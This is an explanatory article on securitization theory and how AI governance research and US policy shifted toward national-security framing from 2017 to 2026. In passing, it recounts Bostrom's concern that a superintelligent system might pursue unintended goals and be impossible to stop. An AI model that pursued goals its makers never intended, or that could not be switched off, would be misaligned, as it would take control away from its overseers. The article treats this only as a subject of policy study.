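# Securitization of AI Governance Research and the National-Security Framing of AI Policy

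## What does it mean to say that an issue has been securitized?

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside the normal politics of open debate, bargaining and trade-offs. The word came from banking, where it has a different meaning. *Securitization Theory* (Balzacq, 2011) notes that the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver brought it into the study of security in 1989. Scholars now apply it to artificial intelligence because, since about 2017, much research and advocacy on governing AI has dealt with export controls, rivalry between the United States and China, and work with defense and intelligence institutions. Whether this shift counts as securitization depends on the definition, which security scholars dispute more than textbook accounts suggest.

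### One rule, described twice

Suppose a government requires AI developers to protect their model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, by encrypting the files, logging who opens them and reporting any breach. The weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns because anyone who copies them and has enough computing hardware can run the model.

Treated as industrial regulation, a rule requiring AI developers to protect their model weights is fairly routine. The weights are a trade secret, theft hurts the firm and perhaps its customers, and a commerce ministry compares that harm with the cost of compliance. When the ministry publishes a draft, small developers complain that only large firms can afford the logging, and open-source groups point out that they give their weights away on purpose. The ministry softens a clause, and a firm that breaks the final rule pays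 a fine.

Now a minister presents the same rule as a matter of national defense. She says a hostile state's intelligence service is trying to steal the weights, and that if it succeeds, the country will lose a lead on which its survival depends. The government scales back the consultation because a public debate would show the adversary where the gaps are. Intelligence officers vet the engineers, and the evidence for the threat stays classified. The open-source objection, previously one interest among several, begins to sound like a plea to arm the enemy. The rule's wording may be identical, but the minister has claimed the right to decide the matter by a different process and to go further if she must.

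### The Copenhagen School

The standard vocabulary for this shift comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) is the main statement of the Copenhagen School. They were responding to colleagues who wanted to extend "security" beyond armies to cover poverty, human rights and the environment. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that this was a mistake, because if "security" covers everything desirable, the word loses its content but keeps its associations with threat, defense and the state.

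Ole Wæver asked what people do when they call something a security problem. His answer drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had observed that some utterances perform an act instead of describing one, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. On this view, "security" is a speech act. By uttering it, a representative of the state moves a matter into a special area and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

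Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the parts of the 1998 definition, and the minister's speech contains all of them. She is the *securitizing actor*, the person who declares something under threat, usually someone whose office gives the claim authority. The state is her *referent object*, the thing to be protected. A referent object can also be an industry in the economy, a nation or religious community in society, or a single species in the environment. The theft is the *existential threat*. Wæver reserves that term for a danger that would make every other question pointless if the political community failed to meet it, because the community would no longer be there to settle it. The *extraordinary measures* (the 1998 book also says "emergency measures") are the secrecy, the vetting and, in the extreme case, the use of force.

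The *audience* may be the public or a circle of officials and legislators. Until the relevant audience agrees, the minister has made only a *securitizing move*. If parliament rejects it, the move fails and the rule goes back to the commerce ministry. In this theory, every issue is non-political, political or securitized at a given time. The safety of model weights was non-political as long as nobody outside the laboratories cared who held a copy, and it became political with the ministry's draft. *Desecuritization* is the return of a securitized issue to ordinary bargaining.

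Read strictly, the definition excludes much of what officials call national security. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field, Buzan and his co-authors judged that attempts to securitize the environment had mostly led to "politicization only". Environmental dangers had gained attention and budgets, but hardly anyone had broken the normal rules to address them. The same may be true of much AI policy that is labeled as security.

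### Why the theory leaves open whether the threat is real

An analyst who uses this theory asks how elites came to treat the theft of AI model weights as a security problem, not whether foreign spies are trying to steal them. Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". In a later passage, which E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes, he called "securityness" a quality "not of threats but of their handling". The response can be far out of proportion to the danger. In the usual example, which Critical Legal Thinking gives, traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments accept traffic deaths as a fact of life and have suspended civil rights and gone to war over terrorism.

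The theory applies equally well when there is no danger. Balzacq recounts how, in 1678, an English perjurer named Titus Oates invented a Catholic conspiracy to murder King Charles II. The securitization succeeded completely, and courts sent seven men to their deaths for treason while Parliament barred Catholics from both its houses.

Balzacq argues that if defining a threat is a political act, leaders are accountable for the definition as well as for how well they respond. But he also thinks the Copenhagen School overstates the power of words, because some threats are what he calls "brute". A typhoon, for example, wrecks a town whatever anyone says about it. This objection counts against the claim that speech creates danger, but not against the more modest claim that how a government treats a danger is separate from how large the danger is. Most applications need only the modest claim. Stolen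 model weights, for instance, will run on the thief's machines whatever a minister says about them. Someone who says that AI has been securitized is therefore taking no position on whether the threat is real.

The founders were less neutral about whether securitization is good. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics", and he had the Cold War in mind. Communist governments in Eastern Europe tied public order to their own survival, so almost any contact with the West could count as a threat. He argued that West German diplomats made change possible by reassuring those governments, which left them fewer excuses to invoke security. Critics reply that some dangers, above all climate change, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment, and a few scholars have proposed moral criteria for deciding when securitization is justified.

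### Which audience, in what circumstances

The 1998 definition makes securitization depend on the audience but says little about it. Michael Williams, a political theorist sympathetic to the project, called the concept of the audience "radically underdeveloped". Balzacq addresses this with the *empowering audience*, the people who have a direct connection with the issue and can let the securitizing actor take the proposed measures. Others may support or oppose the measures, but their consent isn't required. *‘Securitization’ revisited* discusses Paul Roe's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which shows that a leader can act without the wider public's support. Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support but went to war anyway because he had Parliament's formal agreement.

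What persuades an audience also depends on the setting, which Mark Salter classifies as popular, elite, technocratic or scientific. A warning about stolen weights might persuade a defense committee but not the engineers who would have to work under the new rules. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a theoretical paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, similarly predicts that as long as commercial AI consists mainly of published research, open-source software and governance by many parties, the people who work on it will resist the security frame because it does not match their daily experience. To overcome this resistance, political actors would have to present commercial development itself as an existential matter. The paper infers this from theory and does not test it.

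Balzacq thinks the effect of the word "security" depends mostly on the circumstances in which someone says it, whereas on the original account the word transforms those circumstances. He returns to Oates to show why. Many Protestants blamed Catholics for the fire that had burned London in 1666. The heir to the throne was a Catholic, and so was Louis XIV of France, whose armies had invaded the Netherlands. England was therefore ready to believe Oates's lie. Institutions can also make a difference. Curley and Herington compared avian flu policy in Southeast Asia and concluded that Vietnam's centralized state securitized the disease with little resistance, while in Indonesia local administrations kept frustrating the capital's efforts.

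For AI, this means that similar speeches in Washington, Brussels and Beijing may produce quite different policies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares AI policy in the three places to explain this difference. It argues that securitization theory explains why AI reached the security agenda but explains little about what officials then do, which depends on the habits of each administration.

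Neither amendment solves the practical problem of how to tell whether an audience has agreed. Resonance, unlike a vote, is not easy to observe, and Balzacq admits that a threat image can come to prevail in a society without anyone explicitly agreeing to it. One proposal is to treat a change in policy as the sign of success, but policies change by degrees, and no one has established how large a change is enough.

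### Securitization without speeches

Didier Bigo, the scholar most closely associated with what others call the Paris School, studied migration in Europe. He argued that officials had turned it into a security issue less through speeches than through administrative work, such as population profiling and risk assessment, and through the habits of security professionals, with their "ethos of secrecy". Police officers, border guards and intelligence officers share a professional world in which migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking form one "security continuum". Once an issue is treated as part of that continuum, people stop seeing it in other ways, for instance as a question of inequality. Tugba Basaran added that governments have used ordinary laws to set up waiting zones in airports, which look like exceptional places. If she is right, exceptional measures cannot be the test of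 whether an issue has been securitized.

In the case of the weights rule, securitization on Bigo's account doesn't require a minister to say anything. Developers might have to list staff by nationality on a form, and procurement contracts might require security clearances. An intelligence agency might place a liaison officer in a company's building, and after a few years the company might hire its security chief from the same agency. Bigo would consider this a completed case of securitization, though a scholar trained in the Copenhagen approach would find neither the declaration nor the audience they look for.

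Scholars disagree about whether an issue becomes securitized through what people say about it or through how officials handle it, and the two tests can give different answers for the same case. Most scholars who have studied European asylum policy say that the European Union securitized it. But Christina Boswell looked at public debate after the attacks of September 11, 2001, found very few attempts to link migrants with terrorism, and spoke of an absence of securitization. Anyone who claims that AI policy has been securitized therefore needs to say whether they mean speech or practice. The practice test covers more cases, but if routine vetting is enough to meet it, it is hard to name a regulated industry that would not count as securitized.

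The world of security professionals that Bigo describes often includes academics and other experts, whose presence gives scientific authority to what the practitioners claim to know.

### Dangers without enemies

Many dangers have no enemy behind them, and the security frame handles these badly. Wæver made this point about the environment, since states have practiced security as a contest between wills and pollution has no will. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, an article on climate politics, Corry called the alternative riskification and distinguished it from securitization. Other writers had suggested that risk was a new form of security, which made exceptional measures permanent and aimed them at hypothetical dangers. For Corry, a security threat causes harm directly, so security policy acts against the threat. A risk consists of conditions that make harm possible, so risk policy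 acts on those conditions. Securitization also legitimizes exceptions, while riskification legitimizes precaution, which can go on indefinitely.

The second approach, called *risk-based framing* here, treats a danger as a lasting condition to manage through precaution and regulation. A risk-based version of the weights rule would depend little on who the thief was. Officials would ask what makes theft likely and what makes a stolen model harmful, then set permanent standards for storage, testing and incident reporting that apply to every developer. AI attracts both framings because it presents both deliberate threats, such as spying, and unintended ones, such as accidents. A system that pursued goals its makers never intended would not fit neatly into either category.

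Von Lucke, Wellmann and Diez, also writing on climate, instead treat risk as one variety of securitization, so their category is wider and they count fewer cases as normal politics. Keeping risk and securitization separate lets researchers ask whether a government moved from one framing to the other.

### The nation or humanity

The referent object in the minister's speech was her own state, so this is *national securitization*. If she had said that a stolen model could help someone start a pandemic and that everyone alive was at risk, the referent object would have been humanity. Securitization with a referent object larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity, is called *macrosecuritization*.

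Wæver originally left no room for security claims on behalf of humanity. In 1995 he wrote that the concept of security refers to the state and that no tradition of thought about security existed in other terms. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) revised that position. The Copenhagen School had concentrated on states and similar groups because they easily cast each other as threats, and because claims on behalf of the whole world have trouble finding an audience. The paper accepted that more happens above the level of states than the school had supposed. Such claims still have trouble finding an audience, because humanity has no body that can authorize action on its behalf the way a parliament can authorize a war. Nathan Sears, whose dissertation abstract appears in the post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, traced their success or failure to consensus or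 rivalry among the great powers. People who speak for humanity also usually do so from a powerful country, which raises the question in the subtitle of *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), "Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?"

Claims that AI endangers the nation and claims that it endangers everyone can support the same rule, and speakers often make them together. But if the danger is to the nation, a rival's loss may be a gain, whereas if it is to everyone, the rival is a partner whose model weights also need guarding.

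### Who does AI governance research

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, norms and policies that shape how people build and use AI. Its researchers include lawyers, political scientists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists. They work in universities, government bodies, the policy teams of AI companies, specialist nonprofits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and think tanks such as RAND, which has long ties to the US military. Much of the field deals with discrimination, privacy, labor or copyright and does not concern national security. Another part deals with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and with the possibility of catastrophe. Research and advocacy sometimes overlap. The same person may publish a paper on chip supply, brief legislative staff about it and later take a post in government. Such a person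 can be a securitizing actor, part of the technocratic audience that a minister must persuade, or one of the security professionals Bigo describes.

### A four-part test

*Securitisation Theory*, an introductory article from E-International Relations, poses three questions that are a good starting point for analyzing any particular case: "Security for whom? Security from what? And security by whom?" For sorting policies, it helps to treat the third question, the speaker's identity, separately and add two questions about the marks Wæver regards as typical of security problems, urgency and the claim to extraordinary means. For the weights rule, the answers to the resulting four questions differ under each framing.

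| | Ordinary regulation | Risk-based framing | National securitization | Macrosecuritization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | The developer and its customers | Anyone whom misuse could harm | The state | Humanity |
| From whom? | Thieves and competitors | Nobody in particular; weak safeguards are the problem | A hostile state | Anyone who could cause a catastrophe, or the AI system itself |
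| How urgently? | On the usual legislative timetable | Continuously, with no end date | Before the adversary succeeds | Before an irreversible disaster |
| By what exceptional means? | None: fines and audits | None: precautionary standards and monitoring | Secrecy, vetting, intelligence powers, force | Limits and inspections that states would normally refuse |

Real policies will rarely fit one column. A law may name a hostile state in its preamble but impose only audits, which makes the preamble a securitizing move while the policy stays within normal politics. The last question therefore matters most, and the Copenhagen and Paris approaches answer it differently. On the strict Copenhagen reading, a measure is exceptional only if it departs from ordinary rules and there is evidence that an empowering audience agreed to it. On Bigo's reading, the clearance requirement and the liaison officer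 count too, even if every step was lawful and no one voted on it.

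## How did AI governance research turn toward national security?

The people who first studied how to govern advanced AI wanted to protect humanity as a whole, and they worried mostly about the technology itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended and might be impossible to stop. The year before, he and two colleagues had modeled a race to build such a machine, in which each team is tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. Some of those teams could have been states, but the model didn't treat any of them as malicious.

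By the summer of 2026, the American president was ordering the armed forces to adopt AI faster and protect it from foreign adversaries. Governments, researchers' writing and researchers' careers had all shifted toward national security, though at different speeds. The order in which they shifted is evidence of whether researchers led governments or followed them.

### Dafoe's agenda

In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, called for research on "AI grand strategy" in a talk at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He borrowed the term from statecraft, but his strategy was to start from "humanity's highest interests". He went on to direct the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said the center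 had almost a dozen people and traced its work back to Bostrom's book. In its 2018 annual report, GovAI thanked only charitable funders, including the Open Philanthropy Project and the Leverhulme Trust.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research agenda for the new field. Dafoe named four routes to catastrophe: dictatorships that AI makes almost impossible to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a gradual loss of what people value as competition forces them to trade it away. All of these would harm people who had no part in causing them, in other countries and later generations. The remedies he considered ranged from an international body that would only set safety standards to one that would itself control the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

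He also thought it plausible "that the national security perspective could become dominant", and he asked how likely states were to "securitize" AI research. He used the word more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, to mean treating the research "as a matter of national security".

Dafoe thought it plausible, though unproven, that a close AI race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, because a team that is well ahead has time to be careful. If that is right, he reasoned, the leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. Someone concerned with the safety of all humanity can therefore end up recommending secrecy and denying others the technology, policies that a defense ministry would favor for its own reasons.

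Dafoe's circle also had ties to security professionals. The people he thanked included Richard Danzig, who had been Secretary of the Navy under Bill Clinton, and Matthijs Maas, who had already written about AI for a defense ministry.

### The summer of 2017

In May 2017, De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, which examined what AI would mean for small and medium-sized armed forces. The Dutch Ministry of Defense helped pay for the research program. So the security literature on AI did not begin in Washington, and at least one contributor, Maas, also belonged to the circle of researchers concerned with humanity's future.

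The better-known American counterpart is "Artificial Intelligence and National Security", which Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote at Harvard for Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the agency that funds research for US intelligence. They drew lessons from four earlier technologies (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology) and, according to Defense & Aerospace Report's *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017), proposed three goals for policy: "preserving U.S. technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk". Unlike the first goal, which protects a state, the third could protect anyone. The Washington Times (2017) focused mostly on robot assassins and drone swarms, but it also quoted the report's warning that superintelligent systems "pose a potentially existential threat to humanity". In 2017, a report written for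 an intelligence agency could still address both American power and the risk that worried Bostrom.

That notice of Allen and Chan's report appeared on July 18. Two days later, China's State Council released its plan to make the country the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the planners call AI "a new focus of international competition" and want civil-military integration, in which the armed forces and civilian industry share research. But most of their numerical targets are economic, such as a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030. They also expected AI to help with elderly care and the courts, and wanted its development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". National security is one of several reasons the planners give for an industrial policy, and none of their targets requires suspending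 ordinary rules.

The State Council had finished the plan on July 8, so it is unlikely that either document prompted the other. Dafoe dates the first draft of his agenda to the same month. The documents probably share a cause. One candidate is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which Dafoe's agenda called the closest thing so far to a "Sputnik moment", mostly in East Asia. The Chinese planners instead presented their plan as a response to foreign governments, writing that the major developed countries were already using AI strategies to protect national security.

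Western defense institutions were already funding research on the subject in May 2017, but official accounts tend to start with China. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) begins with China's 2017 AI development plan, followed by Vladimir Putin's remark less than two months later that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world", and then the US National Defense Strategy of January 2018, which named AI among the key technologies. This order makes Washington appear to be reacting to its rivals.

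Allen and Chan's report also shows that asking whether researchers led governments can wrongly treat them as separate groups. The two scholars wrote it at the request of the head of a government agency, who was himself a researcher.

### Congress asks a security question

In August 2018, two weeks before Dafoe released the first full version of his agenda, the annual defense authorization act became law and created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other commissioners included Matheny and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

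The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its 756-page *Final Report* on March 1, 2021, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI*. The commissioners warned that within a decade China could overtake the United States in AI and American forces might lose their technical advantage. They wanted the military ready to use AI by 2025, $32 billion a year in non-defense research money by 2026, and domestic chip production at least two generations ahead of China's. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest. They also wanted the United States to commit publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, ask Russia and China to do the same, and hold talks with competitors about how AI might destabilize a crisis.

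This is the language of national securitization, which presents the state as under threat from a named rival, with little time to act. The measures are much less dramatic. Research budgets, visas and a new academy for digital staff are part of normal politics. Export controls on chipmaking equipment and tighter visa vetting for researchers are closer to exceptional measures, but both already existed in some form.

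The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is one of the clearer cases of Congress leading the turn toward national security. Congress had told it to address the country's "national security and defense needs", so it was almost certain to answer in those terms. New employers grew up around the same demand. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, describe their own employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened at Georgetown University in January 2019 to study the security effects of new technologies and to "prepare a generation of policymakers". Young researchers interested in AI policy could now find jobs in Washington that approached it first as a security issue.

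Influence in the other direction is harder to establish. The commissioners recommended coordinated controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021, and the Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment for China in October 2022. The timing is consistent with the report having persuaded officials, but also with officials having already held the same view.

### From ChatGPT to the memorandum of 2024

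OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the subject to a much larger audience. In *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, Muller (2025) studied the British response and found officials who spoke of a "Sputnik moment". She writes that policymakers caught off guard by the public excitement rushed to fit AI into existing cybersecurity frameworks and took many of their ideas about the technology from Silicon Valley companies. Governments were reacting to a company's move, and academic researchers were one of several influences on them.

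In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among many other things, required a national security memorandum. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay urging the United States to build superintelligence before China. Biden issued the memorandum on October 24, 2024. The essay cannot have prompted the memorandum, which had been required about seven months before the essay appeared, but it may have affected the memorandum's tone or its readers.

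The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security with safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing it. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the nearly 40-page memorandum the most comprehensive American statement on the subject so far.

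Several provisions of Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI fit Didier Bigo's account of securitization through routine. Biden gave security officials 90 days to review intelligence priorities so that agencies could better detect foreign threats to the American AI industry, and 180 days to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could disrupt. The committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would give outsiders access to training techniques, and a classified annex covered adversaries' use of AI.

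But the memorandum, though a security document, also covered matters that had little to do with rival states. It called for the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, to run voluntary tests of frontier models before release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", or roughly what a model can do when it acts by itself. Where appropriate, they were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Bostrom had focused on the danger of autonomous systems ten years earlier, and researchers were worrying about the problem long before a president gave an agency the job of testing for it. By then some of them had also taken jobs in the new government AI institutes in London and Washington. This timing does not show whether officials adopted the concern because researchers persuaded them or because ChatGPT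 had made it easy to imagine.

### Dominance, then speed

Soon after his inauguration in January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI. On July 23 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by placing the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" and covers innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the preamble, which Computer Weekly quotes, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a "national security imperative". His officials compared the task to winning the space race, in a passage that CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints. Four years earlier Schmidt's commissioners, who were also concerned about China, had written that the race for AI "is not like the space race to the moon".

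Some of the safety agenda survived the change of tone, though the reasons for the work changed more than the work itself. The entry for the *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists interpretability research (the study of how models work inside), model evaluations and biosecurity among the plan's priorities.

The next directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dealt with the government's own use of AI. Trump signed it on June 5, 2026, and it replaced Biden's memorandum. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it orders a new directive on autonomy in weapons and mentions a reserve of top experts from outside government. It also requires departments to ensure that nobody, including the supplier, can disable or modify without prior approval an AI system that American forces depend on. *National Security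 Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, points clients to a further clause directing agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy. These provisions work through contracts, an ordinary legal tool, but the state is claiming control over a private product on grounds of military need. That comes closer to an extraordinary measure than anything in the unclassified 2024 memorandum.

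Observers disagreed about which way policy had moved. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from governing AI cautiously to adopting it quickly. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, grouped the memorandum with a June 2 executive order on AI security and saw an administration becoming more careful. The two accounts differed because *Speed Over Caution* compared Trump's rules for the military with Biden's, while Klare compared Trump's treatment of AI companies in 2026 with the nearly free hand he had given them the year before. Both can be right, and together they describe a government that wants more control over AI companies and fewer limits on its own use of their products.

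### Researchers who kept to other approaches

Not everyone in the field made this turn. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, published a paper on the dangers of describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage, and Dafoe cited it in his agenda. The same year Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn proposed principles for governing superintelligent AI that included universal benefit and magnanimity. Ó hÉigeartaigh was still arguing against the race framing in 2025. After the Action Plan appeared, he and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that American policymakers should act on China's interest in cooperating on AI risk, though they accepted that some rivalry was inevitable for now.

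Civil-liberties groups objected on different grounds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. Muller worried that relying on technical experts and industry partners leaves less room for public debate about what AI is for. Neither objection depends on a view about China or superintelligence, which may be why such work continued through every change of administration.

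### What "AI security" means now

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Muller, writing that month, found that people in British policy used "AI safety" for guarding against misuse and "AI security" for defending systems against new threats, and that the two terms were easily confused. The distinction hardly arises in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in English, mention a Chinese proposal for an "AI security oversight system" and a China AI Safety and Development Association within a few lines of each other.

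In Washington, "national security" now covers at least three aims in AI policy. One is protecting the technology from threats such as the theft of model weights and distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* lists this among the aims of the 2026 memorandum. Another is protecting the country from people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and model testing serves this aim. The third is keeping AI available to the armed forces, which is the reason for the rule against vendors who might switch it off. This White House concern differs from Bostrom's fear that nobody would be able to switch off a dangerous machine.

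Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, thinks the safety and security vocabularies are converging because the aims overlap. Companies talk about guardrails and alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, while agencies talk about reliability and protection against catastrophe, but much of the engineering is the same. She worries that security work brings classified evaluations and decisions by executives and officials, making a technology used throughout civilian life harder to debate in public. The overlap also makes the label a poor guide to what anyone is working on, since a paper on "AI security" published in 2026 may be about stolen model weights, engineered viruses or a contractor's off switch.

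## Which organizations carried the security framing into policy?

In Washington, the organizations that brought the claim that AI bears on national survival into orders and statutes were a few think tanks, a fellowship program, a federal commission that continued as a private body, and AI companies and their lobbyists. The same people often worked for several of these in turn, so it is hard to tell whose influence a given policy reflects.

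### From research to policy

Whoever commissions a report largely decides its framing by choosing the question. IARPA's director chose the question for Allen and Chan, and Congress chose it for Eric Schmidt's commission.

Congressional testimony works in much the same way, since a committee names its hearing before any witness speaks. On April 16, 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by describing chip smuggling as "a pervasive threat" (Rosen, 2026, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified, and published his testimony as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He cited a publication on China's industrial policy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown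 think tank. Chan told the committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, mattered. But he thought China was "running several different AI races" at once (Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*). Chan accepted the committee's subject and still recommended export controls, but he disputed its picture of the contest.

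Some researchers draft legislation themselves. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 report included draft legislative language that a sympathetic member of Congress could introduce with few changes. More often, writers support an existing bill. An essay in War on the Rocks, a site for defense specialists, urged Congress to pass a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips, and to write minimum export controls into statute so that a later administration could not trade them away.

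Placing staff in government is the most direct route. A researcher who takes a government post may draft a measure herself instead of having to persuade an official. Quotation in the press is much weaker evidence of influence. It puts a phrase before many readers but doesn't show that anyone in authority adopted it, and reporters quote the same few people repeatedly. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at the think tank New America, provided the skeptical remarks for both Capelouto's article and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, another prominent account from the spring of 2026.

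### Think tanks and fellowships

CSET has the best-documented link between research and a government rule, partly through the people who worked there. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford before he ran IARPA. According to Transformer's summary of Wired's reporting, the key work on the October 2022 chip controls was done by several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They included Matheny, as well as Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both advised the Biden White House on technology.

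Not all of CSET's researchers treated AI as a race. In June 2023 Helen Toner of CSET, with Jenny Xiao and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones, so Washington could regulate its own companies without handing China the lead. The article complicates any account of CSET as a source of race language, because one of its senior staff was arguing against the most common use of that language.

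Matheny left the White House in 2022 to become president of RAND. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had helped draft parts of Biden's executive order on AI, including the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report to the government. That requirement fits a risk-based framing at least as well as a race framing. RAND's influence on industry looks closer to the latter. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, attributed the "entente strategy" to a RAND draft. Transformer describes a plan under which a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while denying rivals advanced chips. Authoritarian states could then adopt liberal democracy in return for a share of the economic benefits, or face a militarily superior alliance.

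A RAND draft inspired the best-known plan for winning the AI race, but a few months later, in February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on five problems that AGI could create for American security. One was instability. They warned that states and companies hurrying to get ahead could misjudge one another and cause a crisis.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that has long supplied officials to Democratic administrations. Kurt Campbell, one of its founders, became Biden's chief adviser on Asia. Robert Work, the vice chair of Schmidt's commission, had earlier run CNAS. Its best-known writer on AI, Paul Scharre, published "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" in 2021. He argued that military competition in AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race because countries spend too little on it, but that it is still dangerous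 because armed forces might cut testing short to field systems sooner, and combat might become too fast for people to control.

Schmidt's commission closed in 2021, and he set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) the same year to continue its work. SCSP is the most openly devoted to competition of the five organizations. Its stated purpose is to strengthen American competitiveness as AI changes the economy and war. Yet in March 2025 Schmidt co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" opposed a secret government crash program to build superintelligence because China would probably try to sabotage it. Two months earlier, according to Transformer, Wang had bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell President Trump that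 "America Must Win the AI War".

Horizon fellowships place people with AI expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The program's influence depends on what its fellows believe and what their new employers want from them, so no single argument can be attributed to it. When Politico wrote about the fellows in October 2023, critics complained that they would steer Congress toward remote catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. The complaint did not concern China, but fellows worried about catastrophes may still have found that a rule on frontier models moved faster when its sponsor mentioned China.

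These organizations share so many people, Matheny above all, that their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Other Washington institutions are more hawkish. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies republished a Daily Caller (2025) article warning that China "will control the AI universe" if trends continue. The Hudson Institute's undated event on how the United States could "shape and win the race" featured Anna Puglisi, a RAND fellow, alongside investors, a software trade association and a chip company's head of government relations.

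The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the zero-sum view to policymakers and most think tanks. According to the essay, researchers and officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, and this worry then narrowed to China as the authoritarian state that might both misuse AI and reach AGI first. Think tanks, where people had come to AI through concern about catastrophe, plausibly helped make this connection, though the essay does not test the idea.

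### The case against the companies

A 2026 preprint by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell focuses instead on the AI industry. The preprint, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites as "When the Chips Are Down", traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu, a journalist, drew on it for the article in Transformer, an AI policy publication that Hashim edits, so the preprint and the article count as one piece of evidence.

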